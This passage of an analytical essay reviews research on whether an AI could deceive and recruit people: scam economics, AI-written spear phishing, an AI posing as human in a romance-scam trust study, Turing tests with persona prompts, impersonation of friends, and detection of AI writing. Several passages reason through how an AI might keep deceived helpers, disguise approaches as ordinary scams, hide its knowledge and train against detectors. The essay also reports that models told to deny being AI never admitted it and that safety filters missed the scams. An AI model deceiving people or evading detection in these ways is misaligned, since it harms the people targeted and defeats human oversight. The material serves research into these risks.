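But the deceivers were presumably all human. When Tan's accomplices decided how hard to press a tired volunteer, or a North Korean programmer joined a morning meeting, they could draw on a lifetime of dealing with people. A machine without that background might make mistakes that no human impostor makes. So these cases show that an impostor needs far less than a perfect imitation, but they can't show that a machine would succeed.

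Cases of con artists and impostors are least useful for judging long projects, since most cons end with a payment or a password. The partial exceptions are Collin, who worked alongside Tan for about two years, and the employers who kept North Koreans on the payroll. They cooperated for so long because they were getting useful work, so the arrangement seemed to suit them. An AI could perhaps keep deceived helpers for years in the same way, if each job looked ordinary and paid properly. It would have much more trouble with any job whose purpose the helpers could work out and would object to.

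## What phishing and organised scams show

Phishing is better evidence than famous cons of how often deceivers succeed. Phishers send messages that appear to come from someone trustworthy, to get people to click a link, type in a password or send money. Criminals do this on an enormous scale, and researchers can send harmless versions and count the clicks.

### Why some scammers tell implausible stories

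Of the scam emails that Herley (2012) examined in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. Most people with an email address have received a stranger's request for help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, and the story is so notorious that scammers would seem better off claiming to be from almost anywhere else.

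Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this by the cost of labour. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to write back to anyone who replies, perhaps many times, and he earns nothing from people who back out at the end, whom Herley calls false positives. A ridiculous story drives away nearly all of these people before they reply, including anyone who would search for the story online or mention it to a sensible relative. It also drives away some people who would have paid, but the labour the scammer saves is worth more than the money he loses.

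Herley puts this as a condition. Let d be the share of people who would pay in the end, G the scammer's net gain from each of them, and C the cost of working on somebody who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if the gains, d × G, exceed the losses, (1 − d) × C. Rearranged, that is:

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, each success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

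Suppose a scammer emails a million people and can choose between two stories. (All the figures in the table are invented.)

| | Plausible story | Implausible story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 200 |
| People who eventually pay | 30 | 20 |
| Income at $2,000 each | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Human labour at $50 per reply | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| **Result with human labour** | **$440,000 loss** | **$30,000 profit** |
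| Machine labour at $0.50 per reply | $5,000 | $100 |
| **Result with machine labour** | **$55,000 profit** | **$39,900 profit** |

With human labour, C is $50 and G is $1,950, so the scammer loses money unless at least 2.5% of the people who reply pay. Only 0.3% pay after the plausible story, compared with 10% after the implausible one.

Herley inferred the scammers' motives from their emails and didn't ask any of them. Some may copy a text that other scammers use. But his explanation can hold even if they don't understand why the text works, since people who send unprofitable emails will tend to give up.

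### What changes when labour is cheap

In the example, the plausible story becomes the better choice once a reply costs less than about $2 to handle. The scammer can then afford to talk to sceptics and to people who need months of attention before they act. Today's scam emails are crude partly because human time is expensive, so they are a poor guide to what an AI would write.

Cheap labour also weakens two things that now protect people. The first is that different people fall for different tricks. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer profits most by attacking 34% of the people who would fall for a scam. If those same people were split evenly among twenty scams, each needing its own campaign, the scammer would profit most by attacking only about 2% of them, because rarer victims are harder to identify. A machine that could talk to everybody at little cost would have less need to identify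 them.

The second is deliberate time-wasting. Some volunteers, known as scambaiters, pretend to be interested so that scammers spend hours on them. Ten thousand fake replies would cost the scammer in the example $500,000 if people handled them, but only $5,000 if machines did.

However, each failed approach could expose an AI's secret plan. Herley leaves out this kind of risk because he assumes that online scammers run almost no risk of arrest, so a failed approach wastes only effort. Suppose the AI needs twenty helpers, one person in a thousand agrees, and each approach has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the plan. It would need about 20,000 approaches, and the chance that at least one exposed the plan would be about 86%. The AI could lower that risk by making its approaches look like ordinary scams, which few people bother to investigate.

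### One person in a thousand or one chosen person

If a request works on one person in a thousand, someone who tries it on 5,000 people is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once, but someone who needs a particular person to agree to the same request has only a 0.1% chance.

Breaking into an organisation often falls somewhere in between, because fooling any one employee may be enough. According to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), about 9% to 20% of people fall for simulated phishing in controlled tests. Even at 9%, an attacker who emails fifty employees has a 99% chance of fooling at least one, if each decides independently. The chance of fooling the head of finance is still 9%, or less if she is more careful than most. These tests measure only small acts, such as clicking a link.

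Choosing the right people to approach is also hardest when few would agree. Herley points out that a scammer needs many examples of past victims to learn how to identify likely ones, and he lacks those examples when victims are rare. He may also be unable to tell whether his plan is any good, because even if one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average, there is a 37% chance that the first thousand all fail. A gang looking for lonely people with savings has plenty of cases to learn from, but an AI looking for a technician who will mix unexplained vials would have hardly any and would have to rely on what it knew about people in general.

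### Phishing emails written by AI

An attacker who needs a particular person can improve the odds by tailoring the message to that person, which is called spear phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves doing this by hand and took about 34 minutes per target, mostly on research. Their AI tool did the research and writing for about four cents per target. At those rates, a thousand targets would take about fourteen weeks of full-time work by hand, or cost about $40 with the tool.

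To test the tool's emails, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, who expected to receive marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. A generic phishing email got 12% of its group to click a link. An email by human experts got 54%, as did emails written entirely by AI, and AI emails that a person had checked got 56%.

The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering research work to students of any subject, while the AI wrote a separate email to each person using what it had found about them online. The trial therefore compares two methods of attack, and doesn't show whether the AI would match the experts if both had the same information. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction despite the equal scores. The advantage over the generic email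 is too large to be explained by the small group size.

Later work suggests that personal details help, though less dramatically. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had the AI model GPT-4o write phishing emails to them, and then asked how convincing the emails were. The least tailored emails mentioned only the workplace. Further levels added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. Each level raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that someone would say they'd click by 28%. If 20% would click on the least tailored email, that makes about 34% for the most tailored one. (The 20% is invented.)

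But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did details that didn't suit an email. Knowing what a target's colleagues are working on helps an impostor only if the information is right, and Heiding and colleagues' tool researched the wrong person in 4% of cases.

The participants in Francia and colleagues' survey knew that every email was fake, so their answers don't show what they would do with a real one. The researchers chose a survey because a field trial would have meant sending people deceptive emails about their real colleagues. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes another study that asked people to judge AI-written emails, because testing the emails on their intended targets would raise serious ethical problems. Researchers therefore have the least direct evidence about the most tailored attacks. Francia and colleagues say that earlier findings are mixed on how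 persuasive AI-written phishing is.

AI can also help the person receiving the email. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that wrote their emails, to judge whether emails were suspicious. It caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would be useless in an office, yet it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 18. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* reports that AI email agents can fail more than 97% of the time when someone has chosen their instructions to make them fail.

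### Inside a romance-baiting operation

Clicking a phishing link takes a second, but many of the things a superintelligence might want from people would take much longer. Romance baiting is a better comparison for these, because the scammer befriends or courts somebody online for weeks or months before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of these scams, mostly in connection with compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The others included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They described three stages:

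1. **First contact.** Workers message large numbers of strangers and find out who has money and seems receptive.
2. **Trust-building.** They become part of the target's daily life through frequent, friendly messages.
3. **Extraction.** A senior member of the gang takes over and gets the target to invest more and more.

In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making first contact with victims and building trust. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, and handled management and technology. The proportions may differ elsewhere.

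Most of the work needs little talent. New workers get training, a ready-made character and detailed guidance on what to write. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry. The gang had chosen that industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it. Like the impostors whose colleagues only wanted working code, the survivor had to be convincing only about what the targets would check.

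The gangs also have to solve Herley's problem of false positives. Their workers talk to people and drop anyone who has little money, seldom replies or keeps expressing doubts, rather than filtering people with a silly story. This takes a lot of labour, which the gangs can afford because they coerce their workers.

Gangs have their most skilled people extract the money because a mistake would waste weeks of work. The insiders say this takes improvisation, close attention to the target's emotions and quick answers to objections. That supports the view that gaining someone's trust is easier than getting them to make a sacrifice. But the gangs' reluctance to delegate doesn't show whether AI could do this work, and they may have other reasons for keeping trafficked workers away from the money.

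All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model. Gressel and colleagues think full automation is inevitable as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds. This forecast is plausible because the work is repetitive and done in text.

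The compounds also show that coercion, rather than persuasion, can keep many people at work on a long project. False job offers brought in some of the workers, and debt and the threat of violence kept them there. An AI without guards of its own would have to leave the coercion to human gangsters, who would have their own plans for the workers and the money.

### A seven-day test of trust

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each volunteer would spend a week chatting with two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners played similar characters and followed a week-long plan based on real scams, although the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner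 tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who began the main trial, ten dropped out, leaving 22 to analyse. On average, they trusted the AI more than the human partners. If people trusted both equally, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. Volunteers also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called talking to it "almost addictive". The AI got 46% of them (about ten people) to install its app, while the human partners got 18% (about four).

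An ordinary chatbot would have been recognisable as an AI because it answers instantly in long, tidy paragraphs, never writes first and doesn't track how much time has passed. The researchers had to build software around the model to give it a more human pace and style, a daily routine, a memory of earlier conversations and the ability to resume contact after a silence. These are mostly texting habits, and none required the model to think like a human. The researchers also instructed the model to deny being an AI, and its developers' safeguards failed to stop it from doing so. In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were given the same instructions and directly challenged 300 times about being an AI. They never admitted it.

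Some volunteers became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know too much. One asked their partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. The AI sometimes made worse mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time. It apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse. Nearly everyone who had doubts decided that their partner was human.

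After the week, the researchers revealed that one of the partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Hindsight bias may explain why the answer seemed obvious, but not why so many people got it right, since 22 people tossing coins would do as well only about once in 16,500 attempts. The two partners must have differed in ways the volunteers could notice. The AI passed as human during the week because nobody was looking for a machine or had a reason to compare the partners.

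The evidence that the AI was better at getting people to act is much weaker than the percentages suggest. Ten people obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human, but in a standard exact test for paired answers, that difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, whereas the AI recommended a productivity app, so some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app.

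The human partners were also beginners. They were university staff with six hours of training who took part as one of their regular work duties. A scammer with months of practice, working under threat, might have done much better. The trial shows only that this AI did at least as well as some lightly trained staff, who may have been less interested in the conversation than the AI appeared to be. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) claims more than the trial supports when it cites the two percentages as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators.

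Gressel and colleagues suggest that their volunteers were harder to fool than a typical victim because most were educated people from a university. That may be so, but the researchers had assured them that both partners were people, an advantage no scammer has. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas a real target can stop replying on the first day. Installing a harmless app during a university study carries little risk, so we can't infer from it how many would have sent money.

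Software might not have warned them. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' safety filters on 250 simulated conversations from the first two stages of romance baiting, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. One filter caught nearly 98% of simulated tax scams, which contained threats. The early part of a romance scam is friendly conversation, so a filter that checks each message for harmful content has nothing to detect. A detector that tracked how the whole relationship developed might do better.

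### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count AI-related fraud separately. The FBI received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about a million complaints in total. AI-related cases therefore made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

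The FBI acknowledges that these figures could be too low, because a victim who never realised that an AI wrote the messages can't report that. They could also be too high in some respects. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the complaints as ones that "contained references to" AI, and a victim may wrongly suspect AI or mention it because the scammer was selling a fake AI investment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) adds the label "AI Related" to another type of crime for tracking, so the label doesn't mean that the crime would have failed without AI.

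The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. That doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative, because people tend to lose a lot in investment scams of any kind, and these accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. AI-related cases made up only about 7% of the $8.6 billion that victims reported losing to investment scams.

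The figures don't show a trend yet, since 2025 is the first year with a separate count. They also don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. About one attempt in 45 ended in a complaint if they approached a million people, or about one in 45,000 if they approached a billion.

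## Experiments in which machines try to pass as human

The volunteers in the week-long scam trial took an AI for a person partly because nobody had told them to look for a machine. In a Turing test, the judges know they may be talking to a machine, and their job is to identify it. That makes the test harder for the machine than many real deceptions would be, although the conversations are much shorter and a judge who gets it wrong loses little or nothing.

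In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to convince her that they are the human, and she has to pick one. Many researchers use a simpler two-party version, in which she talks to one partner and decides whether it's a person or a machine. Both versions measure how often the machine fools the judge. A rate of 50% in the three-party version means that judges did no better than guessing, but in the two-party version it has to be compared with how often judges decide that real people are human.

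### Why 50% isn't always chance

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes a test in which each judge chatted for five minutes with one partner, either a person, GPT-4, the older model GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, according to a review of this research in *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

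How often judges call a machine human has to be compared with how often they call real people human. A judge who calls everybody human will pass every machine, and a suspicious one may pass hardly any, even if neither can tell machines from people. In this experiment, judges called real people human 67% of the time and GPT-4 human 54% of the time. If half their partners had been people and half GPT-4, they would have been right about 57% of the time, which is slightly better than guessing.

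*Human or Not?* (Jannai et al., 2023) turned the two-party test into an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in a month. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, 73% when the partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot. Bots therefore fooled players in only 40% of the games that involved one. These figures imply that roughly four in ten partners were bots, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time, not far below the players' 68%.

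The three-party version avoids this problem because the judge has to choose which of her two partners is human. If she guesses, she will pick the machine half the time, however trusting or suspicious she is.

### Seeming more human than people do

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 three-party games. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Games lasted up to five minutes and typically contained eight messages.

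Some of the models got only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and some facts about the experiment. Others also got a persona prompt, with instructions to speak as a young, introverted person who knew a lot about internet culture and used slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games against real people, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56%. Without it, they won 36% and 38%. GPT-4o without a persona won 21%, about the same as ELIZA's 23%.

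The results without a persona also depended on who was judging. GPT-4.5 won 42% of those games with the Prolific judges, which is within the range that guessing could produce, but only 28% with the students, who could clearly tell it from a human. When it used the persona, the students picked it as the human over their classmates in 69% of games.

A machine can be judged human more often than people are because judges can't observe whether a partner is human. They compare each partner with their own ideas of how people and AIs behave, and those ideas are partly wrong. Some judges picked ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and one wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". They had learned from commercial chatbots to expect an AI to be polite and helpful, so ELIZA's rude and unhelpful replies made it seem more human.

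A 73% win rate also shows that GPT-4.5 differed noticeably from the people it played against. Judges who saw no difference would have picked it as the human half the time. These judges mistook the difference for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human, so reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of games.

Jones and Bergen accept that the result can be read as showing that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people, but point out that real people differ from one another in the same way. If two people played against each other, the one whose manner better fitted the judge's expectations would tend to win. The human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. A judge who learned to distrust that sort of person would catch GPT-4.5, but would also mistake many real teenagers for machines.

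Jones and Bergen, not the models, chose the winning persona, after trying five prompts and seven models. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do it. An AI that planned its own deceptions would need some of that second ability, but not much, because the prompt is now public and testing several personas on strangers to find the best one is simple.

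### Why some tests catch the machine

Jones and Bergen report that earlier three-party tests with older language models caught the machine more than 90% of the time. In another strict test, whose designers kept closely to Turing's instructions and set no time limit, only one participant misidentified GPT-4 Turbo. These results look like a flat contradiction of the 73%, but the experiments differ in several ways at once:

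| Test | Machine | Time | Judges | Judges took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, two-party | GPT-4 and others, with personas | 2 minutes | anyone who visited the website | 40% |
| *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, two-party | GPT-4 with a persona | 5 minutes | Prolific | 54% |
| Jones and Bergen, three-party | GPT-4o without a persona | 5 minutes | students and Prolific | 21% |
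| Jones and Bergen, three-party | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | students and Prolific | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, three-party | GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | Prolific | 59% |

The model and its instructions probably explain much of the difference in results. Under the same rules, GPT-4.5 won but GPT-4o without a persona lost about four games in five, so it isn't surprising that other researchers easily identified models of that generation as machines.

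Longer conversations may also help the judge. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 Prolific users who had to talk for the full 15 minutes and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each partner. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, which can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 73% because both the model and the length had changed. LLaMa-3.1 played in both experiments with the same persona, and its win rate among Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence of an effect. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more as a better guide to whether a model could keep up a long deception.

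The students were better judges than the Prolific users, possibly because they had more in common with the human players. They could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges more accurate, but none of the judges was an expert hired to catch a machine. Judges also didn't learn after a game whether they had been right, so they couldn't improve with practice.

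Players of *Human or Not?* had other reasons to guess wrong. They had 20 seconds to write each message, which could be at most 100 characters long. Many people also pretended to be bots for fun, which must have lowered the 73% score for recognising people. Judges in a serious test don't face these problems, though they may not have much reason to try hard either.

Together, the experiments show that a language model with a well-chosen persona can convince ordinary people that it is a human stranger for at least 15 minutes of text conversation, even when they are looking for a machine and have a real person to compare it with. The strict tests show that success depends on the model and the setting. All the models tested are older than those AI companies now offer, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what current systems can do.

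### Questions that catch a machine

Few judges asked difficult questions. They made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and in half of the games they asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. Only 12% of games included questions to test knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

Some of the most accurate judges typed nonsense, and others used jailbreaks, which are messages meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it has been told. Few judges tried either, so it isn't clear whether the tricks helped or whether skilful judges happened to use them. Even if the tricks helped, a more capable model might learn to respond to nonsense as a puzzled person would.

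Questions about human experiences were among the least useful for telling machines from people. People have written a great deal about falling in love and feeling wind on their faces, so a model can easily produce a suitable answer. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that a machine would need a human life to pass as human. It doesn't directly test French's version, which relied on rating questions.

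Jannai and colleagues found much the same in their far larger collection of chats. Players who asked bots about relationships or personal opinions were right about 60% of the time, no more often than usual. When somebody commented on spelling, players caught the bot only 54.7% of the time. Some bots had instructions to make spelling mistakes, and players seem to have taken these as proof that they were talking to a human. Players caught the bot 68% of the time in conversations about geopolitical conflicts, perhaps because the bots lacked recent news.

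Gaps in a partner's knowledge were often a better clue. Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's games came when the judge decided that someone was human because they lacked knowledge any AI should have. To pass as human, an AI that knows far more than people do therefore has to hide most of what it knows. A superintelligence would have to keep track of this in every conversation, but it could presumably manage, since a persona prompt already gets present models to do it fairly well.

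### Speech

A machine posing as a human on the telephone has to get the voice and timing right as well as the words. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a test for AI systems that converse in speech. Players listen to five dialogues per round, in Chinese or English, and decide after each one whether a particular speaker is human or machine. They earn points for accuracy and are ranked on a public leaderboard, which gives them some incentive to judge carefully.

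Players only listen, so they can't test the speaker by typing nonsense or asking where to get lunch. The test can therefore measure how human a system sounds in an ordinary conversation, but not how well it would fool a suspicious caller. *Human or Machine?* also takes a score above 50% to mean that listeners can't tell the system from a person. As with GPT-4's 54%, that doesn't follow if listeners judge real people to be human more often than they do the system. None of these experiments included a video call, in which the system would also need a face that matched its voice.

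### Imitating somebody the judge knows

Fooling someone who knows the person being imitated should be much harder. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues tested this in *Who are you?* (2026) with the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two partners, someone she knows and an impersonator pretending to be that person. They discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper.

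Wellyanto and colleagues first had ten groups of three friends play the game without any AI. Judges found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, a score that guessing could easily produce. This is surprisingly low for people who knew each other well, but the rules ruled out the obvious way to identify a friend, since a judge could be disqualified for asking about something private, such as last year's birthday present.

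They then built an AI impersonator of the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations over roughly ten years. It also had his personality test results, notes on his writing style, and an autobiography he wrote in an hour. They didn't need to train a model, and each reply cost about four cents.

Twenty of the author's friends played against the AI, believing all the players were people. In the first round, the AI and one of the friends both claimed to be the author, and judges picked the AI in 7 of 10 games. Later the AI played against the author himself, and judges picked the author in 13 of 20. There were too few games to distinguish either result from chance. If judges could identify the author 65% of the time, it would take about 85 games to have an 80% chance of showing it. The author was also answering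 two chats at once in the games he played, which may have made him seem less like himself.

When Wellyanto and colleagues asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Several had noticed that the AI overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis, wrote "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and said "let's gooooo" at the wrong point in the conversation. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't answer back, though the author would have. In one game, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and the AI didn't take up the reference. French's critics and defenders would both expect mistakes much like these, since the AI had learned how the author wrote but had a weaker grasp of which parts of his life mattered to whom.

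Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared friends with strangers as judges. They used a small language model to build several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked the real replies and the imitations by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. The strangers had only a short profile with details such as education and work.

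The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers preferred one of the imitations to the real replies, although the acquaintances found it among the least convincing. That version could look up old messages but hadn't been trained on the volunteer's way of writing, so its answers were full and sensible but didn't sound like the volunteer. An impostor who tested imitations on strangers could choose one that the target's acquaintances would find unconvincing. This was a case study with one volunteer and twelve judges, and a larger model might have done better with the acquaintances too.

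Another kind of copy, a "digital twin", is meant to predict what a particular person would answer or choose. Peng and colleagues, whose research Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, built such twins by giving a language model more than 500 of a person's answers to survey questions. Across 164 measures, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the person's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A twin's answers would therefore account for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people on a typical measure. The twins did only modestly better than a model that knew nothing about the individual.

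This matters for persuasion as well as impersonation, because an AI could practise on a copy of its target. These results suggest that today's copies would often react differently from the real person. They also show that writing like someone and predicting what they will do are separate problems, and that current systems are better at the first. They don't show how good a copy a superintelligence could make, especially if it had the target's private emails as well as answers to a questionnaire.

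### Differences that people miss

A judge can fail to spot a machine because nothing in its text gives it away, or because she overlooks the clues. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected answers from people and from GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving things like lies, irony and misunderstandings. They then showed judges one human and one AI answer about the same story, and asked some judges to pick the AI's answer and others the human's.

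More than 3,800 people served as judges, and the two models also judged answers from their own generation. The table gives each judge's sensitivity. A score of 0 means the judge did no better than guessing, 1 means the judge was right about 70% to 75% of the time, and a negative score means the judge was wrong more often than right.

| Judge | Source of the AI answers | Sensitivity when picking the AI | Sensitivity when picking the human |
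|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Human judges were good at telling GPT-4's answers from people's, mainly because GPT-4's were longer. When GPT-4 was the judge, it treated long answers as a sign of AI if it had to find the AI, and as a sign of a human if it had to find the human. GPT-5's answers were closer in length to people's, and human judges who had to pick out the human answer did only a little better than guessing.

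But a simple statistical program could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time, and GPT-4's 98.3% of the time, using a dozen features of the text such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The human judges had most of the information they needed in front of them but didn't use it, whereas GPT-5 associated dense punctuation and repetition with AI and typing errors with people.

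These results support the earlier conclusion that a judge with software can catch imitators that would fool an unaided reader. They probably overstate how well this would work on real messages, because the program always had one human and one AI answer to compare and had learned from examples of both. An AI that knew about the typing errors could make some, as the bots in *Human or Not?* did, but removing every such difference at once would be harder.

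People found GPT-5's answers harder to recognize as machine-written than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 was also much better than GPT-4 at recognizing such answers. If this trend continues, the best detector of a superintelligence's writing may be another system of similar ability, which people would have to trust. Asking it to explain its verdicts might not help much, since Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices.

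### Whether the AI style is a limit or a choice

The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people recognise AI text, though many regular readers of it say they recognise it at once. Zhao and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but no better at identifying human ones. Jones and Bergen found no advantage for frequent users in live chats, where the models were playing a character.

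Some readers are much better than others at spotting AI writing. In an informal test, an essayist asked his audience to tell his own writing from AI imitations of it. Most of them couldn't, although younger readers did much better than older ones. Another writer found the answers obvious from the same texts. The essayist writes plainly, whereas the imitations were slick, with strings of three descriptive phrases and many sentences of the form "it's not this, it's that".

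People disagree about why the style persists. Some think AI companies have focused on other things because they earn more from models that write good code than from models with a distinctive voice. On this view, a model that first learned to predict all kinds of human writing should be able to imitate people much better. The persona results support this view, since GPT-4.5 won twice as many games when its instructions described whom to imitate.

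The opposing view is that it is hard to train models to write well. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but it can't check in the same way whether a paragraph sounds like a particular person. Companies can pay people to rate the paragraphs, but this is slow and expensive and may teach the model what the raters like. Some users say AI fiction has hardly improved in the past year, while AI coding has improved a great deal.

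One proposed solution is to reward a model whenever a second model, skilled at recognising authors, attributes its writing to the person it is imitating. Claude Opus 4.7 has a reputation for this skill, but in a quick trial it seemed to mistake Claude's imitations of the essayist for the essayist's own writing. The training would therefore also need to reward text that doesn't look like AI writing. Nobody in the discussion had tried this, so it is only an obvious next step.

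Instructions alone probably aren't enough to rid a model of telltale habits. Wellyanto and colleagues told their impersonator not to repeat messages, and six participants still noticed it repeating itself. This is evidence that the older model they used couldn't reliably avoid repetition even when instructed to. But the general style of today's chatbots is poor evidence of how an AI trying to pass as human would write, because companies haven't trained these products to hide what they are. A superintelligence with a reason to hide could train itself against detectors and drop any habit they detected, including the strings of three phrases that some readers have learned to look for.

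## Experiments that compare AI and human persuaders

Judges in a Turing test only have to say whether they are talking to a person or an AI. Other experiments measure persuasion directly by having people and AI systems try to persuade strangers of the same thing.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison so far, four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Across 18,978 conversations, AI and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't pick the most striking analysis afterwards. The first three experiments were about British politics and the fourth about giving to charity.

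### How they measured persuasion

In the political experiments, participants first rated how far they agreed with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money. The rating was the average of their answers to three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation with a persuader who was trying to raise the rating. Participants could leave the conversation after two exchanges, and then they answered the same questions again.

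People's answers can drift between one questionnaire and the next even if nobody argues with them. Some participants therefore chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something that had nothing to do with politics, as a control. A persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings of the people they talked to and those of the control group, allowing for where everyone started. If people who start at 40 end at 41 after the control chat and at 54 after an argument, the effect is 13 points. (These figures are invented.)

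An average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. However, someone who began at 48 points would have needed to move only slightly to be counted as changing sides.

### Amateurs, debating champions and canvassers

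The human persuaders ranged from beginners to professionals. The random laypeople were 132 members of the public. The selected laypeople were the best 87 of 1,154 people who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

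| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone.)

Skill matters, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random members of the public. But the AI outperformed the debaters by an even larger margin.

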